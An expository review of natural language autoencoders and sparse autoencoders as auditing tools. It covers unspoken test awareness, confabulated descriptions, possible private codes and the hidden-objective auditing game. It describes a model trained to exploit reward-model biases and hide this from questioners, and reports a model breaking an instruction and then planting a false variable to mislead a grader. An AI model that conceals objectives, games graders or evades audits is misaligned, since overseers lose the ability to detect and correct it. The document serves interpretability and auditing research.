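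Descriptions also have a maximum length, just under 500 tokens for Claude and 150 in later experiments on open models. The training texts can be longer than that, so the verbaliser cannot simply copy everything the model has read.

### How many bits a description can carry

A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens is about the size that many open models use. A description of 150 tokens from such a vocabulary carries at most

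$$150 \times \log_2 150{,}000 \approx 2{,}580 \text{ bits.}$$

A 500-token description can carry at most about 8,600 bits. By the description-length formula for SAEs, a dictionary of 32,768 units with 100 active takes about 2,200 bits, which is below that limit. But a description actually carries far less than its limit, because English is predictable. At 4 bits per token, 150 tokens would carry 600 bits, and some of those would be noise, since the verbaliser picks its words partly at random. Text may therefore take somewhat fewer bits than an SAE code, but it also reconstructs less of the activation. The SAE that Ayonrinde and colleagues analysed recovered 93% of the variance, although in a much smaller model.

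Text can express relations between concepts more easily than an SAE can. An SAE adds up dictionary vectors, so it could have units for Alice, Bob and lending but would need further units to record who lent the book to whom. A sentence records this through word order. Text also avoids the limit on dictionary size that keeps rare features out of an SAE. For example, the NLA can write "the user may be testing the assistant" without reserving a code for that idea, because English already has the words.

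The verbaliser may omit an idea even when it can express it. A phrase about test awareness takes up about 5% of a 150-token description, and the reward favours including it only if no other use of those tokens would lower the error more. If test awareness made up 0.1% of an activation's squared length, leaving it out would add only about 0.001 to the squared error.

Nearby text allows much greater compression. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor for the open model Qwen3-8B that read only the last 12 tokens of the original text instead of a description. Those tokens carry at most about 206 bits, yet the reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that read activations from 12 consecutive tokens reached about 0.8. An FVE in the 0.60s therefore requires no insight into the model beyond the words it has just read.

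### Unspoken awareness of being tested

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, NLAs suggested that the model sometimes recognised a test without saying so in writing. Applying an NLA to every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. To measure test awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls. A language model graded the NLA's descriptions for these tokens, and the researchers counted a transcript as showing test awareness if the grader flagged at least one. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand, and their judgements matched the grader's 97% of the time.

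A transcript counts as aware if the grader flags even one of its descriptions, so small error rates can have a large effect on the measure. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, with independent errors, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. In ordinary conversations the actual rate was under 1%, so the grader must have wrongly flagged fewer than about one description in 5,000 there.

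Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers changed the situation in three ways that should raise or lower that belief and checked whether the measure changed as expected.

The researchers first compared tests with real use. The measured rate of test awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic reports rates of 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified. The grader flagged two of 50 transcripts from the company's own use of its coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

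The researchers also steered the model with a vector that they computed by subtracting the model's activations on a matched control prompt from those on a prompt saying it was being tested. They applied the vector at every layer. On all six evaluations they tried, measured awareness rose when they added the vector and fell when they subtracted it.

Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

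Adding the steering vector is the weakest of these tests, because the vector comes from text about testing and a verbaliser would pass just by translating it back into words. The comparisons between prompts are more natural, but the verbaliser could have inferred "benchmark" by itself. It is a copy of Claude and can recognise benchmarks, so an activation that represented only "formal chemistry question with four options" could be enough. The data-processing inequality guarantees that the evidence came from the activation, but not that the original model had made the inference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a verbaliser could make such inferences, and suggest that it has less opportunity to do so because it receives one activation instead of the whole transcript.

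They recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being in a test.

On the blackmail test, the only evaluation where written test awareness exceeded 5%, the method found less awareness than appeared in the model's written responses. Sampling explains part of the shortfall. If the relevant passage makes up 1% of a response, 50 random tokens will miss it about 60% of the time. But sampling can't explain why the suspicion was also missing from descriptions of tokens right beside the passage where the model wrote it. The absence of test awareness from a set of descriptions is therefore not good evidence that the model had none.

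### False claims about the context

Some claims in a description are about the text the model was reading. Readers can check these against the text, and many are false. For example, when Opus 4.6 read a passage about Korean historical records, its NLA named a source the passage did not mention, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were right more often than claims about named people or specific details, and that most false claims were at least related to the passage. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

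These checks cannot cover statements about what the model is planning or suspects, which matter most to an auditor. Such statements could be more or less reliable than claims about the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found instead that an index combining unsupported claims with writing faults rose with FVE, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96.

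The descriptions also became more useful for answering questions. Lek and colleagues gave a language model a question about a passage, together with either the NLA's description of that passage or its description of a very similar passage with a different answer. After the warm start, the correct answer was about 2 to 3 times as probable with the right description as with the wrong one. A few hundred updates later, it was about 3 to 11 times as probable. So a description can carry more information while more of its statements are false. One NLA wrote "Gellell" and "Ellzell" for a passage that gives a singer's real surname as Grizzell. Both names are wrong, but they may still help a reconstructor that has learned to associate such endings with the right activation.

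Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. If activations have length one and $\mu(z)$ is the average of all activations that would receive description $z$, the lowest possible average error is

$$2 - 2\|\mu(z)\|.$$

The reward for a description depends only on the average of the activations that fit it. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "east or west" rules out half of the possibilities, but east and west average to zero, so it gets no more reward than an empty description. Flow-NLA, an alternative, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. If the noisy copy points north-east, the activation probably points north or east, and "east or west" then indicates east.

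The table shows the share of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support.

| Model | Anthropic's released NLA | Repeat of the standard training | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | – | – |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful as those from standard training. Most of their claims still lacked support, because the new reward also depends on how well a description predicts the activation, not on whether it is accurate about the text.

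Another remedy is to reward true claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing continued training three NLAs for 50 steps with an extra reward from a language model that checked claims against the text and its likely continuations. Claims became substantially more accurate, and most other abilities did not suffer. When they penalized false claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague, with phrases like "academic event or presentation announcement". The checker is instructed to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state, so this training improves those claims only if accuracy about the text carries over to them.

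### Looking for a hidden code

A more worrying possibility is that the verbaliser and reconstructor develop a private language, in which the text reads as English but the useful information is in something like word choice or paragraph order. The text's apparent meaning would then mislead readers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their bullet points, all of which change the form but keep the meaning. FVE dropped only slightly each time, and the drops did not grow during training. Rewriting descriptions to be coherent, or summarising them in two or three sentences, lowered FVE much more, but both of these remove content.

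In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) repeated the paraphrase test on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The typical paraphrase moved the reconstruction by 2.1% of the distance to the reconstruction for a different conversation, while shuffling all the words moved it by 15.2%. Denamganaï infers that any private convention concerns word order, but ordinary English meaning also depends on word order, so the shuffling result is weak evidence of such a convention. One in twenty paraphrases moved the reconstruction by more than 25%, and nothing in their wording distinguished them from the rest.

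Both sets of tests can detect a code that depends on the form of the text, but they would miss one made of false statements. If a verbaliser always wrote "Portuguese fishing village" for passages about textile workshops, a paraphrase or a French translation would still mention the fishing village, so the reconstructor could recover the activation.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found such codes in small NLAs trained on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstruction depended on some false wording. To confirm that the codes were private to the trained pair, Dingeto swapped in a reconstructor that had never seen the pair's descriptions. Changing a claim that carried a code damaged the reconstruction 53% to 89% of the time with the original reconstructor, but only 8%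 to 23% of the time with the new one, while true claims kept their effect. Nobody has shown such codes in Claude's NLAs, but the paraphrase and translation tests are not evidence against them.

### Starting an NLA on false descriptions

In a 2026 robustness study, researchers tested how much an NLA's honesty depends on the summaries it starts from. They trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code, using 20,000 documents instead of 100,000, and varied only Claude's instructions for writing the summaries.

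In the mildest version, every summary ended with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never varies uses tokens without helping to tell activations apart. In another version, Claude wrote a love of Carthage into the body of the summaries. The city still appeared in 9% of descriptions after 100 steps but only 0.6% after 200, so training evidently removes material that doesn't help reconstruction.

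False material that does help is a separate case. In the main experiment, Claude wrote summaries that were related to the text but false. For example, it summarized a notice about a Latin American textile workshop by claiming that the craft began in Portuguese fishing villages. Claude judged the finished NLAs' claims against 1,000 new passages. In the study, a "plausible" claim is one that is true of the passage.

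| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The NLA that started on false summaries ended up reconstructing activations almost as well as the ordinary NLA, but its text was still wrong about nearly everything. Reinforcement learning made this NLA only slightly more truthful and made the ordinary one less truthful.

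A few true words may account for most of the reconstruction quality. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the fragment correctly, even when told to say only false things. The researchers also trained an NLA on just the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the final token, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. In an earlier test on Gemma 3 12B, *some observations about nla explanations* found that deleting the final paragraph of a description damaged the reconstruction much more than deleting the other two together. In a later run, an NLA that began with attempts to quote the last 64 tokens also ended at 0.67. Its output loosely imitated the text and got details wrong, but usually included the correct last word.

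The false statements may also have helped, if Claude's errors varied systematically with the text and the reconstructor learned the pattern. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations. To measure how much information the false statements carry, one could replace them with equally false ones from other passages while leaving the final word intact.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

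An NLA's verbaliser has only a few hundred tokens to describe thousands of numbers, so a description that lets the reconstructor rebuild the activation must contain real information about it. This is the starting point of the case for trusting NLA descriptions, but a description can contain real information without being true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a sentence can pick out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. The robustness study found such a case, in which the FVE was 0.68 but fewer than one claim in a hundred was plausible.

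Denamganaï used the reconstructor to test how well an NLA's descriptions identify an activation and how well their individual claims describe it. In all 320 comparisons, the reconstruction from an activation's own description was closer to that activation than the reconstruction from a description of another conversation. When Denamganaï changed a single claim in the description, for instance from trademark law to copyright law, the original gave the closer reconstruction only 60.2% of the time (95% interval 47% to 73%), where guessing would give 50%.

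This result is less damning than it looks because the test treats the original description as true. Lek and colleagues found that about 93% of the claims in this NLA's descriptions were unsupported or contradicted. If the original claim was often false, even a perfect judge of truth would have had little reason to prefer it. The comparison does show that a single claim barely affects the reconstruction score.

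Dingeto reached a similar conclusion by altering 1,517 specific claims from the same NLA one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. The share of claims that reflect the activations is probably higher, since the test also missed most instances of a topic that the activations were known to contain. Probes recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as accurately as the general topic, so many details may be absent from the activations, with the verbaliser generating plausible ones instead.

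The robustness study can fairly be criticized for using a small, dated model and a fifth of the usual data. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, with 64% of its claims about themes judged plausible, 28% of those about entities and 24% of those about details. But its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either NLA in the study, so the comparison also confirms that accurate reconstruction is a poor guide to whether an NLA's claims are true. Larger models help, but apparently only up to a point. Among Anthropic's released NLAs, the share of claims that were unsupported fell from 93% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 76% for the 27-billion one, and was no lower for the 70-billion one.

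The experiment shows that the reward does little to correct errors in the summaries an NLA starts from. This matters even though nobody would deliberately start an NLA on false summaries, because the starting summaries' claims about hidden suspicions or plans are guesses. Their claims about the text are a better starting point, since Claude can see the text.

The strongest reply comes from editing a description and observing how the model's output changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with the related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two results to the model's activation, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the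 time.

A second edit changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token, without mentioning the output. The model's instructions stated that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always answered with an even number when the user asked for an odd one. Steering with the difference made by the edit produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector did.

These edits show that the reconstructor follows the ordinary English meaning of the words involved and that the resulting directions influence behaviour. This is evidence against a private code for "reward". It is weaker evidence that the original descriptions were true, because a vector that means "penalty instead of reward" might change the answer regardless of what the model represented before the edit. The number experiment is also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the underlying behaviour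 through Anthropic's public interface.

A particular description is better supported when someone later confirms its predictions by other means. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or other languages. The NLA's descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched languages, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.

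Dingeto proposes checking the verbaliser's claims with probes instead of the reconstruction score. The method, RECAP, trains the model under study further so that chosen content stays easy for a probe to read. On Pythia-160M, a probe then ranked the verbaliser's true claims above its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the training. But researchers have to choose the content beforehand, and the method changes the model, an objection that also applies to codebook features.

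### Information that the text does not give away

Researchers can use models with a secret to test directly whether an NLA merely restates what the model has just read. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve models that had been trained to hint at a word without saying it. The verbalisers had been trained only on the original models, yet their descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave verbalisers the difference between a secret-keeping model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the word for most of the models.

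Bazzani and Mossing found that their descriptions mentioned the word most often at the very start of the model's reply, before the reply contained any hints. This makes it less likely that the verbaliser was guessing the word from hints in the conversation.

They also looked for knowledge that a model has but does not report. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. With almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of a few random activations than from the document itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the documents alone, so for questions like these an auditor might be able to use a stronger model instead of the NLA, unless the audited model is already the strongest available.

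In another test, a broken tool made a clerical task impossible, and Qwen invented the missing result without admitting it. Some descriptions of the invented passage used phrases such as "mock license records". A judge looking for signs of fabrication wrongly flagged only about 1% of descriptions from honest transcripts. The detection rate varied too much between training runs for Bazzani and Mossing to use it to compare versions of the NLA.

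This test also suggested a way to cover long transcripts with less compute: average the activations over a stretch of tokens and describe the average. Detection of fabrication improved as the stretch grew, until it extended beyond the invented passage. Any averaging made detection of the secret word worse, because the word appears in the descriptions mainly at one position. A suspicion that appears at a single token would probably be lost in the same way.

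Auditors often ask why a model made a mistake. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions could distinguish wrong answers caused by a misleading hint from wrong answers the model would have given anyway. Performance improved sharply in the first 100 training steps and then levelled off, and none of their changes to the method raised it much. They suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

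Longer training made some descriptions worse. After the first 100 steps, the NLAs' reconstructions kept improving, but their descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for a maths problem that Qwen had solved without showing its work, and less accurate about the period of a book. A developer who chose the version with the highest FVE would therefore have picked one that was worse at both than an earlier one.

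## Finding a hidden objective through compressed activations

A more direct way to judge a compressed description is to give it to an auditor and count how often the auditor finds a known secret. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with a language model that Anthropic trained to pursue a hidden objective. Auditors have investigated it in three rounds, first with SAEs and later also with an NLA. The model's developers know the objective, so they can check each audit's conclusion.

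### How the model got its objective

During reinforcement learning, a second network called a reward model often scores a language model's responses in place of human raters. If the reward model has systematic errors, the language model can earn high scores by exploiting them instead of being helpful. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit such errors and conceal that it was doing so.

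Marks and colleagues first trained the model on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which supposedly found 52 biases that all reward models share. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, but others could hurt people, such as a penalty for advising users to see a doctor. They then used supervised examples and reinforcement learning to make the model act on 47 of these biases.

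They left out the other five biases to test whether the model had learned a general objective or only 47 separate behaviours. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B with a simpler training method. The resulting model also exploited biases that its training data described but that it was never trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general objective.

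The same objective leads the model to conceal it, because one of the 52 biases is a severe penalty for admitting that flaws in this kind of training affect a model's behaviour. Before its final stage of training, the Llama copy would explain its odd habits by citing the Oxford study. That stage trained it to resist attempts to extract a confession, and afterwards it almost never gave this explanation, even when the automated questioner already had access to the secret.

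An auditor who notices chocolate in a recipe for onion soup has found only an effect of the hidden objective. To win the game, the auditor has to discover that the model has learned that its odd behaviors exploit errors in reward models.

### Human teams and the first automated agents

In the first round, four teams of researchers audited the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the objective. The fourth, which had neither the model's weights nor its training data, failed to find it.

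SAEs were among the successful teams' tools, but the SAE's training data included the synthetic documents that planted the objective. An SAE unit's label comes from the texts on which it is most active, and here those texts could be the same documents. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research digest, describes the SAEs in this game as largely a semantic search (a search by meaning instead of exact words) over incriminating data. On that view, the SAE's success shows that it could lead auditors to a document, but not that it could reveal an objective from activations alone.

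Some methods needed no activations. When Marks and colleagues had the model continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% of the continuations revealed something about reward-model biases. At that rate, at least one of twenty independent continuations would do so about 91% of the time. The same method almost never worked on the finished Llama copy, so its value depends on how thoroughly the developers have trained the model to conceal its objective.

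Human auditors can play the auditing game only once, because they then know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken and colleagues therefore built AI agents that can start afresh each time. A single agent, which could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It tended to stick to its first hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

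Repeated attempts could explain a good part of that gain. Four independent runs with a 13% chance each would include at least one success about 43% of the time, but the pooled system also has to identify which of its findings is correct. Bricken and colleagues warn that they developed the agent on the same game they used to test it, so its success rate may not hold in other audits.

They also varied the SAE's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that the agents could succeed when this data included the synthetic documents, but failed when the SAE was trained without them. In a real audit, nobody would know which documents to include.

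### An SAE and an NLA without the documents

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with an SAE and an NLA, both trained only on generic data. They placed both at the same layer, just before the middle of the model, where Lindsey and colleagues had found a feature for reward-model bias. The auditor was a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the original game. Because the auditor changed, the new win rates aren't comparable with those from 2025.

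Another model graded the final reports. A report won if it established that the audited model contained knowledge of its biases as a documented phenomenon; naming individual habits was not enough. The researchers added a clause crediting evidence from inside the model, which the earlier rubric had undervalued. The clause could favour interpretability tools over data search, but it applies equally to SAEs and NLAs.

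The table combines the paper's findings with the win rates that Anthropic gives in its summary.

| Training data the agent could search | Neither tool | With the SAE | With the NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Under 3% | Under 3% | 12–15% |
| All training stages | Fewer wins than with the synthetic documents' corpus alone | No reliable gain | More wins |
| Only the corpus containing the synthetic documents | Search alone did well | No reliable gain | No gain |

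In a typical successful run without training data, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in the response and applied the NLA to that response. Some of the NLA's descriptions identified the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases", most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. In a separate check on nine prompts, the descriptions sometimes mentioned the Oxford study by name, even when the prompt was a general question such as "What is your hidden goal?"

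The SAE gave the agents units for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias. The NLA didn't help the agents find significantly more habits either. It mainly helped them connect a habit they had already found to the idea behind it.

Agents did better when they could search less of the training data. An agent with access to data from every training stage seemed to expect the problem to come from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and mostly searched there. An agent with only the corpus that contained the synthetic documents often searched for "reward model" and found those documents almost immediately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs were almost a distraction in this case. A readable description of activations may add nothing for an auditor who has the data and searches the right part of it.

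### Whether the SAE had a code for the objective

The simplest explanation for the SAE's failure is that it never learned a feature for the concept. How often a concept appears in the training data limits whether an SAE learns it, and generic text never mentions an invented study. If the model's representation of reward-model bias is never active on that data, learning a feature for it would not improve the SAE's reconstructions, even with unlimited width. The 2025 agents succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the documents, which fits this explanation.

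Evidence from the Llama copy complicates it. Sheshadri and colleagues used a standard SAE that had never been trained on the synthetic documents. They summed each unit's activity at the start of the assistant's turn and examined the 20 most active units. One was active when the model added a country's population in brackets, used needless decimal places, recommended films or urged users to vote. It was also active where the synthetic documents mentioned the Oxford study or described the biases.

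In the original Llama, this unit was polysemantic and responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry and machine learning. Training apparently gave it a new role, as in the feature drift that Galichin and colleagues found for refusal. An auditor who relied on the old label would probably have dismissed the unit as a chemistry code.

A missing code and a misleading label are therefore both possible. The Llama result doesn't show which of them made the SAE fail for Haiku, since the models, SAEs and training methods all differ. Sheshadri and colleagues also knew the objective when they examined the 20 units, and they ran no audit to test whether someone without that knowledge would have understood the relevant one. A follow-up on their model, *43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession*, points to dozens of relevant units, which would be harder for an auditor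 to interpret than one.

For Haiku, researchers could separate these explanations by comparing probes trained on raw activations with probes trained on SAE codes. They should train the probes on many different biases and test them on the held-out ones, so that success depends on the concept the biases share.

### What the NLA inherited

The NLA had an advantage over the SAE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues initialized it from the audited model, so its weights already held knowledge of the synthetic documents, even though its training data contained none. They interpret the result as NLA training drawing out knowledge stored in the audited model.

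As with test awareness, the verbaliser's mention of reward-model bias has two possible explanations. The activation may have represented that concept, which the verbaliser then put into words. Or the activation may have represented only chocolate in an unsuitable recipe, and the link to reward models came from information about the Oxford study in the verbaliser's own weights. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule out the second explanation, because the study's existence is a fixed fact that the verbaliser doesn't need to get from the activation.

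Either way, the auditor learns that the model has information about the biases. Only the first case shows that the model was representing this information while it wrote the recipe. The difference would matter for a model that had been trained on the documents but never learned to act on them, because a verbaliser that fills in the study from its training could make that model look as if it had the hidden objective.

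Researchers have found this problem in activation oracles, which are language models fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* notes that an oracle can answer from its own weights without using the activations. In an experiment on censored facts, *Current activation oracles are hard to use* found that an oracle answered more readily when it received no activations.

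The best evidence against pure recall is that the result depends on the layer. NLAs trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned specific biases but never used terms for reward models. If chocolate alone were enough to trigger recall of the study, those NLAs should have used such terms too. Lindsey and colleagues likewise found features for reward-model bias in the middle of the model but not at later layers, which fits the first account better.

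The layer result also weakens the practical case for NLAs. The researchers chose the layer using earlier work on the same model, and most auditors would have no such work to draw on. At two-thirds depth, where Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually train their NLAs, the descriptions would have given an auditor roughly what the SAE did, a set of separate habits. Bazzani and Mossing similarly found, in six models with secret words, that their NLA revealed the word more reliably from an early layer than from the later layer they had trained it on. A version that received activations from 28 layers at once did better on these models, so an auditor may not have to guess the layer.

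A model that reads activations can also perform worse because of what it inherits from its base model. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues trained oracles on small models that had either a preference for Italian food or a fixation on submarines (*Activation Oracles significantly underperform without a safe base model*, August 2026). Each oracle was poor at detecting the habit of the model it came from. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) estimates from the paper's graphs that the rate of detecting the submarine habit was about 70% for the Italian-food oracle and 3% for the submarine oracle.

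Part of that gap comes from the test. The oracles received the difference between the audited model's activations and those of the model each oracle was built on, so for the submarine oracle the subtraction may have removed much of the submarine habit. With raw activations, the figures were about 19% and zero. The experiment with secret words is fairer because it used only raw activations. When prompts asked for a hint, an oracle built on an ordinary model recovered 38.8% of the words. Oracles built on a secret-keeping model recovered 21.6% of that model's own words and 26.7% of other models' words. Most of the loss therefore came from starting with any secret-keeping model, and only about five percentage points were specific to the model's own word. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* also found that oracles trained on a model with a secret word failed to recover the word, although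 it was still present.

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that an oracle learns to ignore anything present in all its training activations, because no correct answer depends on it. The same reasoning applies to NLAs and SAEs. If every activation contains the same component $v$, an NLA's reconstructor can add $v$ to every output regardless of the description, so the verbaliser earns no reward for mentioning it. Similarly, an SAE can store $v$ in its decoder bias without activating any unit. FVE wouldn't reveal the omission, because it measures only variation around the average activation.

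An objective could therefore disappear from a compressed description either because it is rare or because it is always active. The model in the game at least partly avoided the second problem, since its NLA mentioned reward models far more at one token than at others. To find an objective that is always active, an auditor could subtract the activations of a version of the model without it, if one exists.

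One could test how much inheritance contributed by starting an NLA from ordinary Haiku 3.5 and applying it to the audited model. This should be feasible, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report informally that their NLAs transfer well between versions of a model. Its verbaliser couldn't know the name of an invented study, but it could still describe an answer as exploiting flaws in a reward model. Another control would be to give ordinary Haiku's activations to the NLA built on the audited model. If that NLA still mentioned reward-model bias, the idea would be coming from its weights.

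### What one planted objective can support

The game shows that an NLA can sometimes help an auditor without access to the training data find an objective that an SAE at the same layer does not reveal. It is weaker evidence that text is generally the better code for hidden objectives, because this objective came from documents that described it in words. The model had therefore learned phrases that fit it almost exactly. If an objective emerged from rewards alone, the model might have no such phrases, and a verbaliser might describe the objective only vaguely.

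The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. Narrow fine-tuning can leave strong traces in activations, even on unrelated text. MINT Research reports that Szablewski and colleagues used seven methods to train unusual habits into 54 small models, and concluded that the results cast substantial doubt on using such models to evaluate interpretability tools. The hidden-objective model went through a more elaborate procedure than most, but it is only a single example.

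Auditors have also seen related cases that nobody planted. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro after being told not to, then added a variable to its script falsely indicating that it had used none. The NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, though the model never wrote about doing so. This resembles the planted objective, and the false variable is independent evidence that something was wrong. But nobody knows the model's true motive, so the case can't show how often NLAs are right.

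Because the win rate is low, an unsuccessful audit is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. If a run has a 13% chance of finding an objective that exists, one failed run lowers a 10% suspicion only to 8.8%, by the same formula as for a failed search of an SAE's dictionary. Repeating the run with the same NLA would add little evidence if the NLA's layer doesn't represent the objective.
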